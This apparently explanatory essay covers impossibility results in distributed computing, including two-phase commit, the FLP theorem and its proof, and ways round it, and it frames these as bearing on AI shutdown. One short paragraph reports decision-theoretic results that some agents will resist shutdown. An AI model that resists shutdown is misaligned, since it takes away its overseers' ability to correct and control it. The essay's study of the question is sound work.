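# Impossibility results in distributed computing as guides to engineering, and what they suggest for AI shutdown

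## Agreement between machines that can fail

A distributed system is a set of computers that work on a common task by exchanging messages. Impossibility results in distributed computing are theorems about what such systems cannot guarantee. The best known date from the 1980s, when theorists proved that, under certain assumptions about timing and faults, computers that may fail cannot always reach agreement. The subject grew out of the practical needs of banks and other owners of large databases, whose machines had to agree. Engineers went on to build systems that do agree, either by changing the assumptions or by accepting weaker guarantees.

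### The commit problem

Suppose a customer moves 100 dollars from an account in one database to an account in a second, and a third database records the transfer for auditors. The transfer is a transaction, a group of changes that must take effect together or not at all. If the first database installs its change and the second discards its own, 100 dollars disappears. All three must reach the same irrevocable decision, either to commit (install the changes) or to abort (discard them). Fischer, Lynch and Paterson open *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985) with this problem and note that it is straightforward to solve if the machines and the network are completely reliable.

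The classic protocol for transaction commit is two-phase commit, which *Consensus on Transaction Commit* (Gray and Lamport, 2004) describes step by step. An extra program, the transaction manager, coordinates the others.

1. The first database to finish its part saves the work to disk, enters a "prepared" state and notifies the manager.
2. The manager asks the other two databases to prepare.
3. Each of them saves its work and replies that it is prepared.
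4. Once the manager has heard from all three, it records the decision to commit and sends it to everyone.

With three databases, this takes eight messages sent in four successive stages. A database that has not yet prepared may abort on its own, and if one takes too long to respond, the manager aborts the whole transaction. So if a database crashes early, the only consequence is that the transaction is aborted.

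It can be much worse if the manager crashes. Suppose it stops just after all three databases have reported that they are prepared. It may have recorded a commit or aborted before it stopped. The manager typically runs on the same machine as one of the databases, and that database may have installed the transfer just before the machine went down. The other two databases can't tell which happened, so they risk contradicting the outcome whether they install their changes or discard them. They can only wait until someone repairs the manager.

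The system can replace a manager that stops responding, but if the old one was only slow, two managers will then be issuing instructions. Gray and Lamport complain that a standard database textbook does not explain what a process should do when two others both claim to be the current manager. They point out that ensuring this never happens is as hard as the commit problem itself.

### Processes, faults and time

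Theorists use a simplified model to reason about such cases in general. A *process* is one of the computers or programs taking part, and *n* is the number of processes. A *message* is a piece of data that one process sends to another. A *protocol* is the set of rules that determines what each process does and sends, given its starting value and the messages it has received so far. Any protocol will fail if enough processes are faulty, so each has a *fault bound*, written *f*, which is the largest number of faulty processes it is designed to tolerate.

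After a *crash fault*, a process stops and does nothing more. A process with a *Byzantine fault* may do anything, including send contradictory information to two other processes, which Lamport and Fischer (1982) call a "lie" in *Byzantine Generals and Transaction Commit Protocols*. In *Chapter on Distributed Computing*, Lamport and Lynch (1989) regard the ordinary system crash as the most common computer failure and as a suitable model where modest reliability is enough. They think it necessary to assume Byzantine faults where the failure of the whole system could kill people.

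Crashes also differ in whether other components can detect them. In *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach* (1990), Schneider works with "fail-stop" faults, in which a component enters a state that lets the others detect the failure and then stops. Fischer and his co-authors consider crashes without that detectable state. Much of the difficulty of agreement comes from this difference, and whether a process can detect a crash depends on what it may assume about time.

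In a *synchronous* system, message delays and process speeds have a known bound. Lamport and Lynch give the simplest version: a message that a process sends in response to some event arrives within a known time δ of that event. A question and its answer then take at most 2δ. If δ is 10 milliseconds and 20 milliseconds pass with no answer, something has failed. In an *asynchronous* system there is no bound. Messages do arrive eventually, but silence proves nothing, because a process that has crashed and a process that is merely slow look the same from outside. (Between the two lies partial synchrony, in which a bound exists but is unknown, or holds only from some unknown time on.)

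Suppose process B has crashed in one run of a protocol, while in another its messages are still on their way. If process A has received the same messages in both runs, it must act the same in both. Such runs are called *indistinguishable executions*. In *A Hundred Impossibility Proofs for Distributed Computing*, Lynch (1989) counted more than a hundred impossibility proofs in the field and concluded that they all rest on the idea that a process acts only on the information it has locally.

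### Consensus

The general form of the commit problem is *consensus*. Each process starts with an input, for instance 1 for "commit" and 0 for "abort", and the processes must settle on one output. Turek and Shasha, in *The Many Faces of Consensus in Distributed Systems* (1992), define a correct protocol by three conditions, here under their more usual names:

- *Agreement*: all processes that decide choose the same value, and decisions are final.
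- *Validity*: the value chosen was the input of some process.
- *Termination*: every process decides within a finite number of steps.

When processes can fail, agreement and termination are demands on the non-faulty ones only.

Any two of agreement, validity and termination are easy to satisfy without the third. If no process ever decides, no processes disagree or pick an invalid value. If every process always outputs 0, they agree and finish, but they ignore their inputs. If each process immediately outputs its own input, the outputs are valid, but they may differ. The problem is to satisfy all three despite faults.

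Authors differ most in how they word the validity condition. In Lamport and Lynch's version for commit, a single "abort" input forces an abort, and a commit is required only if every input is "commit" and nothing fails. Fischer and his co-authors require only that both outcomes be possible, perhaps from different starting inputs. Lynch recalls that they weakened the condition after finding the proof so that the theorem would also cover commit protocols. Weakening it broadens the theorem because if no protocol can meet a weak requirement, none can meet a stronger one.

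Agreement and validity are *safety* properties, which guarantee that something bad never happens. Termination is a *liveness* property, which guarantees that something good eventually happens. A safety violation occurs at a definite moment, after finitely many steps, and nothing that follows can undo it. For example, once two databases have made opposite decisions, they have broken agreement permanently. A liveness violation can't be identified at any particular moment, because however long the processes have gone without deciding, they might still decide later. Two-phase commit with a dead manager is safe, since no database has violated agreement or validity, but none of the databases can finish.

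Gray and Lamport divide the requirements for commit in the same way. They insist unconditionally that a decision, once made, never changes and that no two databases decide differently. They require progress only when enough of the network works properly for long enough.

### Replication and quorums

Replication is a more general use of agreement than commit. It means running copies of a service on several machines so that the service survives the loss of some of them. The copies are useful only if they stay identical. Schneider's tutorial explains how to keep them identical for any deterministic program, meaning one whose outputs depend only on the sequence of requests it has processed. If all copies start in the same state and execute the same requests in the same order, they go through the same states and give the same answers.

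Replicas must also handle requests in the same order. Suppose an account holds 100 dollars, and a deposit of 50 and a withdrawal of 120 arrive at nearly the same time. A replica that handles the deposit first pays out the 120 and ends with 30 dollars, while one that handles the withdrawal first refuses it and ends with 150. Both have followed their program correctly, but their balances now differ. The replicas can avoid this by running consensus on which request comes first, then on which comes second, and so on. Schneider allows them to relax the rule when the order makes no difference, as with two deposits.

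Payment systems need their replicas to agree on the order of requests, since two payments may compete for the same money. Lock services need this too. A lock service lets only one program at a time do something, such as write to a file, and if two replicas disagree about whose request came first, two programs may hold the lock at once. Google built a lock service called Chubby. *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems* (Burrows, 2006) reported that several Chubby installations each handled a few tens of thousands of clients at once.

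According to Schneider, a service needs only *f* + 1 replicas to survive *f* failures if crashes are detectable, because the one working replica left can carry on alone. That rule is dangerous when a silent replica may only be slow or cut off. If a broken cable divides the machines into two groups, each group may treat the other as crashed and carry on separately, and the account again has two balances.

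The usual protection is a *quorum*, a set of processes large enough that any two such sets overlap as the protocol needs. With five replicas, any three form a quorum, because two groups of three must share at least one machine. Suppose machines A, B and C agree on the deposit as the next request, and then A and B crash. The only quorum left is C, D and E. C still has the decision on record, so the remaining machines can find it and avoid contradicting it. If a cable fault instead separates A and B from the other three, A and B are too few to decide anything and must wait.

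Five machines can thus lose any two, and in general it takes 2*f* + 1 machines to survive *f* crashes in this way. Adding one machine to an odd number doesn't let the cluster survive any more crashes. The documentation of etcd, an open-source data store that works by majority, gives the quorum for *n* machines as *n*/2 + 1, rounded down. A sixth machine therefore raises the quorum from three to four, so the cluster can still lose only two, and it has one more machine that might fail.

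### What an impossibility theorem asserts

Quorums protect safety. They do not by themselves ensure that a decision ever comes, and the theorems concern what a protocol can guarantee in full. Nearly all of them have the same logical form:

*For every protocol in a stated model, there is at least one execution, allowed by that model, in which a stated guarantee fails.*

A small example, which Lamport and Lynch give as a story about two generals, shows how to prove such a thing even about protocols that nobody has written yet. Two databases, A and B, are trying to commit a transaction over a network that may lose messages. Neither may commit until it learns that the other is prepared, so every commit requires at least one delivered message. For any protocol, consider an execution in which both databases commit with the fewest delivered messages, and suppose the last of these goes from A to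 B. If the network instead loses that message and any that follow, A still receives exactly what it received before, so A commits. B cannot also commit, because then both would have committed with fewer delivered messages than the minimum. The protocol therefore leaves one database committed and the other not. The argument assumes nothing about the protocol except that it sometimes commits, so it applies to every useful protocol.

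The theorem does not establish how often the bad execution occurs. Turek and Shasha use the example of two people arranging lunch by unreliable e-mail, and suggest that each send many copies of every message. If at least one copy of each message arrives with probability *p*, an invitation and a single acknowledgement both get through with probability *p*², or about 99.8 per cent when *p* = 0.999. Agreement still cannot be guaranteed, but the lunch nearly always takes place. Whether that is good enough depends on the application, and Turek and Shasha would not want to fly under air traffic control that ran the same risk.

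Lower bounds on delay are similar. Lamport and Fischer proved that any commit protocol able to survive *f* crashes must in the worst case take at least *f* + 1 successive message delays (provided there are at least *f* + 2 processes), even if every process can detect a missing message. A protocol that can survive three crashes will therefore have some executions that take at least four delays. But the same paper contains a protocol in which every process has the outcome after one delay if nothing crashes, so a system whose machines seldom fail will seldom need all *f* + 1 delays.

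An impossibility theorem is different from a report that nobody has succeeded yet. In the early 1980s, the asynchronous commit protocols in use all seemed to have what Fischer and colleagues call a "window of vulnerability", an interval in which the delay of one process could leave all the others waiting indefinitely. Practitioners widely believed that the window was unavoidable. That was a fair inference from experience, but a better protocol could have refuted it. The 1985 theorem showed that if a system is completely asynchronous and even one process may crash without notice, every deterministic protocol has some execution in which no decision is ever reached. The proof assumes a network that delivers every message exactly once, so the result also holds for less reliable networks.

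Such certainty depends on the model. Lynch insists that nobody can fake an impossibility proof, because the proof makes no sense without an exact description of the system and the problem. In the retrospective *Building a Theory of Distributed Systems*, Lynch (2025) writes that impossibility results are easier to find in distributed computing than in the study of ordinary single-machine algorithms, where they are very hard to come by, because each participant in a distributed system has only local information. The exact description that a proof requires also gives engineers a list of assumptions they can try to change. Fischer and his co-authors drew this conclusion themselves. They wrote that their result did not show that such problems have no solution in practice, but that it showed a need for more realistic models of timing and less stringent requirements.

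Decision theorists have proved that agents whose preferences and abilities meet certain conditions will, in some situations, resist being shut down or try to cause their own shutdown. Like the impossibility results in distributed computing, these theorems rest on stated assumptions. It is not obvious whether AI designers can use them as database builders used the distributed computing results.

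## The FLP theorem

Computer scientists call the 1985 theorem FLP, after the initials of Fischer, Lynch and Paterson. It concerns deterministic protocols in an asynchronous system:

*Suppose a protocol never lets two processes decide differently, and suppose that 0 and 1 are both possible decisions. Then it has at least one run in which no process ever decides, although at most one process crashes and every message to a working process arrives.*

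Fischer and colleagues state the theorem as "No consensus protocol is totally correct in spite of one fault", which rests on three definitions. A run is *admissible* if at most one process is faulty and every message to a non-faulty process eventually arrives. A protocol is *partially correct* if no run contains two different decisions, and if 0 is the decision in some run and 1 in another. It is *totally correct in spite of one fault* if, in addition, in every admissible run at least one process decides. Partially correct protocols exist, such as two-phase commit, but none can guarantee a decision in every admissible run.

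### A generous model

The model's assumptions favor the protocol in almost every respect. The network holds each message in a buffer until it delivers it. When a process takes a step, the network gives it either one of its waiting messages or nothing, even if messages are waiting. A process that keeps trying to receive messages eventually gets all of them. The network can therefore delay and reorder messages, but it can't lose, copy or corrupt them. In a single step, a process can receive a message, do any amount of computation and send messages to all the others. If one working process receives such a broadcast, every working process does. Memory is unlimited, there are no Byzantine faults, and only one process has to decide.

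*A Brief Tour of FLP Impossibility* (The Paper Trail, 2008) explains that because the theorem assumes a forgiving system, its result also holds for less forgiving ones.

The broadcast does not guarantee that messages arrive in the same order at every process. Turek and Shasha point out that a common order would be enough for consensus, because each process could broadcast its input and decide on the first value it receives.

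The processes also lack clocks and any means of detecting a crash. Suppose process A is waiting for a message from process B. If A is programmed to wait until the message comes and B has crashed, A will wait forever. If A is programmed to give up after a million steps, B may still be running and its message may arrive one step later. B may meanwhile have acted on information that A never had. Raising the limit doesn't help, because message delays have no bound. Yet a protocol that tolerates one crash has to let A give up on B at some point. Aspnes writes in *Impossibility of asynchronous agreement* that, to meet this requirement, any *n* − 1 processes must eventually decide without waiting for the last one.

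If half the processes may crash, agreement is impossible for a simpler reason: two halves that cannot communicate must each decide without the other. Aspnes points out that FLP is much stronger, since it applies even when only one process in a thousand may crash and the survivors always have a majority.

### Bivalence

A *configuration* is a snapshot of the internal state of every process and all messages waiting in the buffer. An *event* is the delivery of one message to one process, which then computes and sends whatever its program prescribes. Delivering nothing also counts as an event, so a process can always take a step. Since the processes are deterministic, a configuration and an event determine the next configuration. If two events are possible in a configuration and involve different processes, applying them in either order gives the same result.

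A configuration is *bivalent* if both decisions, 0 and 1, are still reachable from it. It is *univalent* if only one is reachable, and is called *0-valent* or *1-valent* according to which one. These terms describe the system from outside, so although the outcome is settled in a 0-valent configuration, there may be no process with enough information to decide yet.

Every configuration reachable from a 0-valent one is also 0-valent. Once any process has decided, the configuration is univalent, because if the opposite decision were still reachable, the protocol could violate agreement. So no process ever decides in a run that stays bivalent. Aspnes presents the proof as a strategy for an adversary who chooses which event happens next and tries to keep the system bivalent forever. The adversary needs a bivalent initial configuration and a way to get from any bivalent configuration to another.

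### A bivalent start

Suppose a system of three processes has no bivalent starting configuration, and consider the inputs 000, 001, 011 and 111, each of which differs from the one before in a single place. Under the usual validity condition, 000 must lead to 0 and 111 to 1, so the outcome must change between two consecutive inputs. Say it changes between 001 and 011, which differ only in the input of the middle process.

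Suppose the middle process crashes before it takes a step. The other two must still decide, because the protocol tolerates one crash. They have the same inputs in 001 and 011 and receive the same messages, so they can't tell the two runs apart and decide the same value in both. If that value is 0, then 011 can lead to 0 and was not 1-valent. If it is 1, then 001 can lead to 1 and was not 0-valent. Either case is a contradiction, so some start is bivalent.

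The argument works for any number of processes. It also works with the weaker validity condition of the 1985 paper, because any starting configuration can be turned into any other by changing one input at a time. Lynch recalls that she and Fischer had already used a chain of this kind in a 1982 paper to show that synchronous agreement with *f* Byzantine faults takes *f* + 1 rounds.

From some starting states, a protocol's decision therefore depends on which messages arrive first and whether a process fails, so the inputs alone don't determine it.

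### Staying bivalent

The model requires every waiting message to be delivered eventually, so the adversary can't prevent a decision by withholding messages forever. The hard part of the proof is showing that the adversary can schedule the deliveries so that none of them settles the outcome. Let C be a bivalent configuration and let *e* be the delivery of a waiting message to process *p*. The claim is that, from C, the adversary can let *e* happen, perhaps after some other events, and the configuration immediately afterwards will still be bivalent.

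Suppose instead that *e* makes the system univalent whenever it happens. We can then label each configuration that the system can reach from C while *e* is still waiting, including C itself, with the decision, 0 or 1, that *e* would fix if it happened at that point.

Both labels occur. Because C is bivalent, some run from it reaches a 0-valent configuration. If *e* has not yet happened there, that configuration has the label 0, because the system stays 0-valent after *e*. If *e* happened earlier in the run, the configuration just before *e* has the label 0, because *e* fixed the decision and the run later reached a 0-valent configuration. The same reasoning gives a configuration with the label 1.

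A chain of single events leads from C to every other labelled configuration, so two configurations one event apart must have different labels. Call them X, labelled 0, and Y, labelled 1, and let *e′* be the event that turns X into Y. (If the labels are the other way round, the argument is the same with 0 and 1 exchanged.) Applying *e* to X fixes the decision as 0, while applying *e′* and then *e* fixes it as 1.

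Suppose *e′* belongs to a process other than *p*. Then *e* followed by *e′* leads to the same configuration as *e′* followed by *e*. That configuration would have to be both 0-valent, because *e* came first and fixed 0, and 1-valent, which is a contradiction.

Suppose instead that both events belong to *p*. Here the order may matter, since *p* can behave differently depending on which message it gets first. So let *p* stop at X, before either event. The others can't rule out that it has crashed, so they must decide without it after finitely many steps. Call the resulting configuration A, which is univalent because a process has decided. But *p* may only have been slow, and both its messages are still waiting. If *p* now resumes and *e* happens, the system reaches the same configuration as if *e* had happened at X and the others had then taken their steps, so it is 0-valent. If *e′* happens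 and then *e*, the same reasoning shows that the system is 1-valent. Both decisions are therefore reachable from A, which is again a contradiction and proves the claim.

In Lynch's summary, the decision in any supposed solution depends on which of two messages reaches a single process first, and if that process fails, the others cannot find out which it was. Two-phase commit has the same problem when the manager stops after all the databases have prepared.

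### The run that never decides

To build the endless run, the adversary starts from a bivalent configuration and keeps the processes in a queue. It takes the first process in the queue and that process's oldest waiting message, or an empty delivery if there is none. By the claim just proved, some sequence of events ends with this delivery and leaves the system bivalent. The adversary runs that sequence, moves the process to the back of the queue, and repeats with the next one.

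Every process takes infinitely many steps in this run and receives every message sent to it, so the run is admissible. The system is bivalent at the end of every stage, so no process ever decides.

No process crashes in this run either. The possibility of a crash matters only because the protocol must tolerate one, which the proof uses twice, each time requiring the other processes to decide without one that is silent. If the protocol didn't have to tolerate a crash, the problem would be trivial, because each process could wait for all the inputs and apply a fixed rule to them. A protocol that tolerates one crash can therefore run forever even when nothing has failed.

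### What the proof assumes

A designer can depart from any of the proof's assumptions. Many of the departures below come from the paper's prize citation, which Lynch reprints in the 2025 retrospective.

| Assumption | Its use in the proof | A possible departure |
|---|---|---|
| Processes are deterministic | An event fixes the next configuration | Let processes toss coins |
| Message delays have no bound | The adversary can hold *e* back for as long as necessary | Assume a bound, at least eventually |
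| Process speeds have no bound | *p* can sleep while the others decide, then wake | Bound the relative speeds |
| Messages may arrive in any order | The adversary chooses between *e* and *e′* | Provide ordered broadcast |
| Processes have no clocks and cannot detect a crash | A sleeping *p* looks dead | Add time-outs or failure detectors |
| Any one process may crash at any moment | The others must decide without it | Exclude crashes during the run |
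| Events at different processes do not interfere | *e* and *e′* can change places | Add shared hardware with stronger operations |
| Every combination of inputs can occur | The walk from 000 to 111 uses the ones in between | Restrict the inputs |
| Both decisions are possible | The walk needs two different ends | None of any use |
| Agreement is exact and decisions are final | A decision makes the configuration univalent | Accept values that are only close together |
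| Some process must decide in every admissible run | One endless run refutes the protocol | Require a decision with probability 1, or only in good conditions |

Some of the assumptions about timing and order matter more than others. Dolev, Dwork and Stockmeyer (1987), in *On the Minimal Synchronism Needed for Distributed Consensus*, examined them separately and found that consensus remains impossible even if all processes run in lockstep. Either a bound on message delay or ordered delivery, on its own, makes consensus possible despite any number of crashes, provided that the protocol keeps FLP's powerful atomic step.

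That proviso is strict. If delays have a bound but a process may pause for an unlimited time between receiving a message and sending its reply, no protocol can tolerate even one crash. If a process can still receive and send in one step, but can send to only one other process at a time, consensus can survive one crash but not two. Dolev and colleagues explain this by asking how many crashes it takes to hide the decisive event. If *p* has told only *q* what happened, both must crash to keep the others from finding out.

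They worked through all 32 combinations of five such settings. Four are minimal, in the sense that a protocol can survive any number of crashes, but a single change for the worse reduces that to one crash or none:

- lockstep or nearly lockstep processes, with bounded delays;
- lockstep or nearly lockstep processes, with ordered messages;
- broadcast, with ordered messages;
- broadcast and bounded delays, with receiving and sending in one step.

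A designer who claims that FLP doesn't apply to a system because it is "mostly synchronous" would need to say which of these conditions the system meets. Turek and Shasha considered even the second combination of little practical use, because the best algorithm they knew for it needed an exponential number of messages.

Bounded delay helps only if messages arrive. *Time Is Not a Healer, but It Sure Makes Hindsight 20:20* (Gafni and Losa, 2023) considers a system that runs in synchronous rounds. No process ever crashes, but in each round one process, possibly a different one each time, may fail to send some of its messages. With more than two processes, this system and the FLP system can simulate each other well enough that consensus is impossible in both or in neither. To simulate the synchronous system, each process in the asynchronous system numbers its rounds and moves to the next one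 once it has heard from all but one of the others. To simulate the asynchronous system, processes in the synchronous system keep re-sending everything they know, so every message gets through unless its sender stays silent forever, and such a sender counts as crashed.

Impossibility is easier to prove in the synchronous system. Gafni and Losa call a configuration *p-dependent* if the decision when all further messages arrive differs from the decision when *p* is silent from then on. No process can have decided in such a configuration. The walk along the inputs gives an initial configuration of this kind, so the proof only has to find another after each round. Suppose the decision is 0 if all messages arrive and 1 if *p* is silent. The proof compares versions of the next round in which *p*'s messages fail to reach no processes, then one, then two, and so on up to all of them. Each version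 produces a configuration that differs from the previous one in the state of a single process.

If all later messages arrive, the first of these results leads to 0. If the last one also leads to 0, it is again *p*-dependent, because further silence from *p* would lead to 1. If the last one leads to 1, then two neighbouring results that differ only in the state of some process *q* lead to different outcomes. If *q* then falls silent, the other processes cannot tell these two results apart and decide the same value in both, so one of the two is *q*-dependent. In either case, the next round also begins undecided. The proof needs no queue, because the model allows messages to disappear.

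Theorists are still extending the result. *On the Decidability of Distributed Tasks with Output Sets under Asynchrony* (2026) derives FLP as a corollary of a theorem about a wider family of tasks. Its axioms for asynchrony, crash resilience and termination don't depend on how the processes communicate.

### Processes that are dead from the start

The 1985 paper also proves a positive result, which shows that it matters when processes die. If a strict majority of the processes are alive at the start and none dies during the run, a deterministic asynchronous protocol can always reach a decision, even though no process knows in advance which others are dead.

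The protocol has two stages. In the first, with five processes, each process announces itself and waits until it has heard from two others, which gives a majority of three, counting itself. In the second, each process broadcasts its input and the names of the two it heard from. It then waits for a second-stage message from every process it has learned of, directly or through others.

Suppose process 5 is dead. Processes 1, 2 and 3 receive messages from one another, and process 4 receives messages from 1 and 2. The second messages from 1 and 2 show that they also received one from 3, so process 4 waits for 3 as well. All four then find that 1, 2 and 3 form a group that depended on no process outside it. There can be only one such group, because each contains at least three of the five processes and any two would overlap. All four processes apply the same rule to the inputs of 1, 2 and 3, such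 as taking the majority, and get the same answer.

Waiting is safe here because a process that sends its first message will also send its second. If process 3 could crash between its two messages, the others might wait for it forever.

### Origin and reception

Lynch, Fischer and Paterson proved the theorem in late summer 1982. Lynch at first regarded the question as purely theoretical. The number of rounds needed for synchronous consensus was known, and the asynchronous case was the natural next step. Fischer had come to the problem from databases, after Butler Lampson suggested it during a visit to Xerox PARC. The first written version, a September 1982 Yale report by Fischer and colleagues, cites a note on replicated commit that Lampson had written at Xerox the year before. Paterson joined while visiting Fischer at Yale.

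Lynch recalled in a *Communications of the ACM* Q&A that she, Fischer and Paterson had first hoped to find an algorithm, because processes that need to agree only approximately on a number can do so asynchronously. When their attempts at exact agreement failed, they looked for an algorithm and an impossibility proof at the same time, and had the answer within a few weeks. The idea of bivalence, which makes the proof so short, came somewhat later.

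The proof is elementary, but as Lynch remembers it, some leading researchers could not quite believe the result and had to go over it several times. Systems researchers were designing commit protocols for databases and arguing informally that the protocols were correct, and the theorem seemed to imply that those arguments must have been wrong. It applies to commit because, as Turek and Shasha note, commit is strictly harder than consensus.

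This is an author's recollection after four decades, and it does not quite fit the 1982 report, which already describes the unavoidable "window of vulnerability" as folklore. Both can be true if the folklore was common but individual designers still hoped, or claimed, that their own protocol was the exception. In two-phase commit, the window is open from when a database has prepared until it receives the manager's decision. After the theorem, a designer could still try to narrow the window or make it harmless, but could no longer claim to have closed it without saying which assumption had changed.

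In 2001 the paper won the field's prize for influential papers, which DISC's *Edsger W. Dijkstra Prize in Distributed Computing* lists under its later name. In the citation, Jennifer Welch and Nir Shavit say the result motivated system designers to clarify the circumstances in which their systems work. Lynch was pleased with the theorem as theory and says she was surprised by how much attention systems builders paid to it.

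The advice to look for better timing models and weaker requirements appears in the conclusion of the 1985 journal version, but not in the 1982 report, which ends with the protocol for initially dead processes. As an example of a weaker requirement, Fischer and his co-authors suggest requiring termination only with probability 1. They cite eight papers, by themselves and other researchers, that had made progress on timing models or weaker requirements since they first announced the theorem.

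## Ways round the FLP theorem

A designer can get around FLP by letting processes toss coins, assuming that the network delivers messages within a time limit at least some of the time, giving each process hints about which others have crashed, or accepting approximate agreement. Aspnes's survey *Randomized Protocols for Asynchronous Consensus* lists the first three among the extended models that theorists used in the two decades after the theorem appeared. None of these methods contradicts the theorem, because each changes either the system the theorem describes or the guarantee it rules out.

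### Tossing coins

FLP applies to deterministic processes. Ben-Or (1983), in *Another Advantage of Free Choice*, allowed random choices and obtained a protocol that works as long as a majority of the processes keep running. Each process holds a current value, 0 or 1, which at the start is its input. With five processes, one of which may crash, each process repeats the following round:

1. It reports its current value to all five processes, itself included.
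2. It waits for four reports. If at least three carry the same value, it sends everyone a proposal for that value. Otherwise it sends everyone a "?".
3. It waits for four of these second messages. If at least one is a proposal, it adopts the proposed value, and if at least two are, it also decides that value. If all four are "?", it tosses a fair coin to get its new current value.
4. It starts the next round.

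No process ever waits for a fifth message, so one crash can't hold up the others.

Suppose the inputs are 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0. A process that misses a 0 receives three 1s and proposes 1, while a process that misses a 1 receives two of each and sends "?". If only one process proposes 1, nobody can decide in this round. The processes that receive the proposal adopt 1, and the rest toss coins.

The coin tosses can't make processes decide differently. Proposals for 0 and for 1 can't both occur in one round, because each needs three matching reports, and any two groups of three among five processes share a member, which reported only one value. If a process decides 1, it has received at least two proposals for 1. Every other process misses at most one of the second messages, so it receives at least one of those proposals and adopts 1. All of them then start the next round with 1 and decide it. If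 all the inputs are the same, every process decides in the first round without tossing a coin. Turek and Shasha point out that chance affects only how long a randomized protocol takes to decide, not whether the decision is correct.

Ben-Or's protocol *terminates with probability 1*, which is a weaker guarantee than the one FLP rules out. Runs in which nobody ever decides still exist, but their total probability is zero, like that of a fair coin coming up heads forever. Abraham and Stern (2024), in *Living with asynchrony and eventually reaching agreement by combining binding and randomness*, stress that randomized protocols also have FLP's endless run. The adversary in the FLP proof knows where each event will lead, but against Ben-Or's protocol it must choose the next event before it knows how the next coin will fall, even though it can see every message and every past toss.

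The protocol is short, but the first full proof that it terminates against such an adversary, with nearly half the processes allowed to crash, appeared almost thirty years later. Aguilera and Toueg (2012), in *The correctness proof of Ben-Or's randomized consensus algorithm*, group the rounds in pairs and show that, whatever the adversary does, some combination of coin results will give all processes the same value by the end of each pair. A pair involves at most 2*n* tosses, so this happens with probability at least 1/2²ⁿ, which is 1/1,024 for five processes. The probability that five processes are still split after 10,000 pairs is therefore below 0.006 per cent, and it approaches zero as the rounds continue.

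This is a very pessimistic bound. Brooker (2014), in *Distributed Consensus*, simulated 100,000 runs with five processes and one permitted crash. Many runs finished in the first round, and Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, called the number of rounds surprisingly low. It is easy to see why typical runs are short. Take the inputs 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0 again, and suppose each process independently misses one report at random. It misses a 1 with probability 3/5, so the probability that all five processes see a tie is (3/5)⁵, or about 8 per cent. (Brooker writes that without failures there is always a majority in the first round, but a process that stops waiting after four reports can see two of each.)

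A hostile scheduler can keep producing the tie. This delays the protocol most when it must survive as many crashes as possible, with *n* = 2*f* + 1. Each process then waits for only *f* + 1 reports, and all of them must match before it can propose a value. As long as the processes hold at least one 0 and one 1 between them, the scheduler can ensure that each process receives both. They all send "?" and toss again until all *n* coins match, which has probability 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ in each round. With 21 processes, that takes about a million rounds on average. Ben-Or acknowledged that the expected number of rounds may be exponential, but proved that it stays constant if *f* grows no faster than the square root of *n*. The difference between the numbers of heads and tails among *n* coins is typically about the square root of *n*, so a scheduler that can hide only *f* reports from each process often can't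 hide the majority.

A shared coin, a source of randomness common to all processes, removes the exponential delay. If all the processes toss it, they all get the same value and decide in the next round. If some have adopted a proposed value instead, the coin matches that value half the time. The expected number of rounds is therefore a small constant, however many processes there are.

However, the scheduler must not learn the coin too early. Decentralized Thoughts (2022), a research blog, describes an attack in which the scheduler lets one process finish with no value, reads the coin, and only then influences what the remaining processes adopt. Aguilera and Toueg proved that putting a shared coin into Ben-Or's protocol works against a strong adversary only if *f* is less than *n*/3. With five processes, the protocol works if one may crash, but if two may crash, the scheduler can prevent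 a decision forever with probability at least 1/2. The remedy, which Abraham and Stern call binding, is an exchange of messages that commits the adversary to a choice before anyone can see the coin. If the coin then defeats that choice with probability α, the processes need about 1/α attempts on average.

Ben-Or's method needs no assumptions about timing. However, it cannot guarantee a decision by a fixed deadline, it still needs a majority of the processes to be working, and to make it fast the designer has to build a shared coin that nobody can predict.

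### Time limits that hold eventually

Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer (1988), in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony*, kept the processes deterministic and changed the assumption about time. They write Δ for the longest time a message may take, and define partial synchrony in two ways, which they describe as games between a designer and an adversary:

- *Δ is unknown.* The designer writes a protocol, and the adversary then picks Δ. Every message arrives within that limit, but the protocol can't have the number built in.
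- *Δ holds eventually.* The designer knows Δ, but the adversary picks a moment, the *global stabilization time*, before which messages may be late or vanish. The processes never learn when that moment has come.

When Δ is unknown, Dwork and colleagues make each round allow one more step for receiving messages than the round before, so the rounds eventually become longer than Δ. If a designer instead guessed a limit and treated every process that exceeded it as faulty, too low a guess could soon make all the processes count as faulty, and the requirements of consensus don't cover what faulty processes decide.

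When Δ holds only eventually, a correct protocol must stay safe even under complete asynchrony, where the network never stabilizes. Suppose late messages could make two processes decide differently. They would do so after finitely many steps, and the network could still stabilize afterwards, so the model would allow a run in which the protocol fails. A correct protocol therefore relies on Δ only to guarantee that it finishes.

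Their protocol for crashes achieves this with locks. In a system of five processes, of which at most two may crash, the processes take turns as coordinator. The coordinator looks for a value that at least three processes can accept and asks everyone to lock it. If three processes confirm the lock, the coordinator decides on that value. From then on, at most two processes could accept a different value, so no later coordinator can find the three it would need to propose one. A process gives up its lock only if it learns that another process has locked a different value in the same turn or a later one, which can no longer happen. Late messages may waste a coordinator's turn, but they can't lead to a conflicting decision.

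After stabilization, every working process decides within 4(*n* + 1) rounds, or 24 rounds for five processes. The time limit therefore needs to hold for only about that long, although for simplicity the model is defined with a limit that holds forever.

The following are the smallest numbers of processes that can survive *f* faults:

| Type of fault | Synchronous | Partially synchronous | Asynchronous, deterministic |
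|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | any *n* | 2*f* + 1 | impossible |
| Byzantine, with signatures | any *n* | 3*f* + 1 | impossible |
| Byzantine, without signatures | 3*f* + 1 | 3*f* + 1 | impossible |

The bounds for partial synchrony are the same under both definitions, even if the processes' speeds are only partially synchronous too. With 2*f* processes or fewer, two halves of the system that can't communicate could decide differently, just as in a fully asynchronous system. Signatures, which stop a process from forging another's messages, make a large difference in a synchronous system but none under partial synchrony, because they can't stop a faulty process from sending conflicting messages to two groups while the messages between those groups are delayed.

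Partial synchrony thus requires more machines than full synchrony, and nobody can predict when a decision will come. Also, if the network can lose messages before it stabilizes, any protocol that survives one crash has some run in which a working process must keep sending messages forever, because it can never confirm that the others have received the decision.

### Hints about crashes

In the FLP model, processes can't tell a crashed process from a slow one. Chandra and Toueg (1996), in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*, asked how much help processes need with this problem to reach consensus. They give each process a *failure detector*, a component that lists the processes it currently suspects have crashed. The list may be wrong, it may change over time, and two processes may have different lists.

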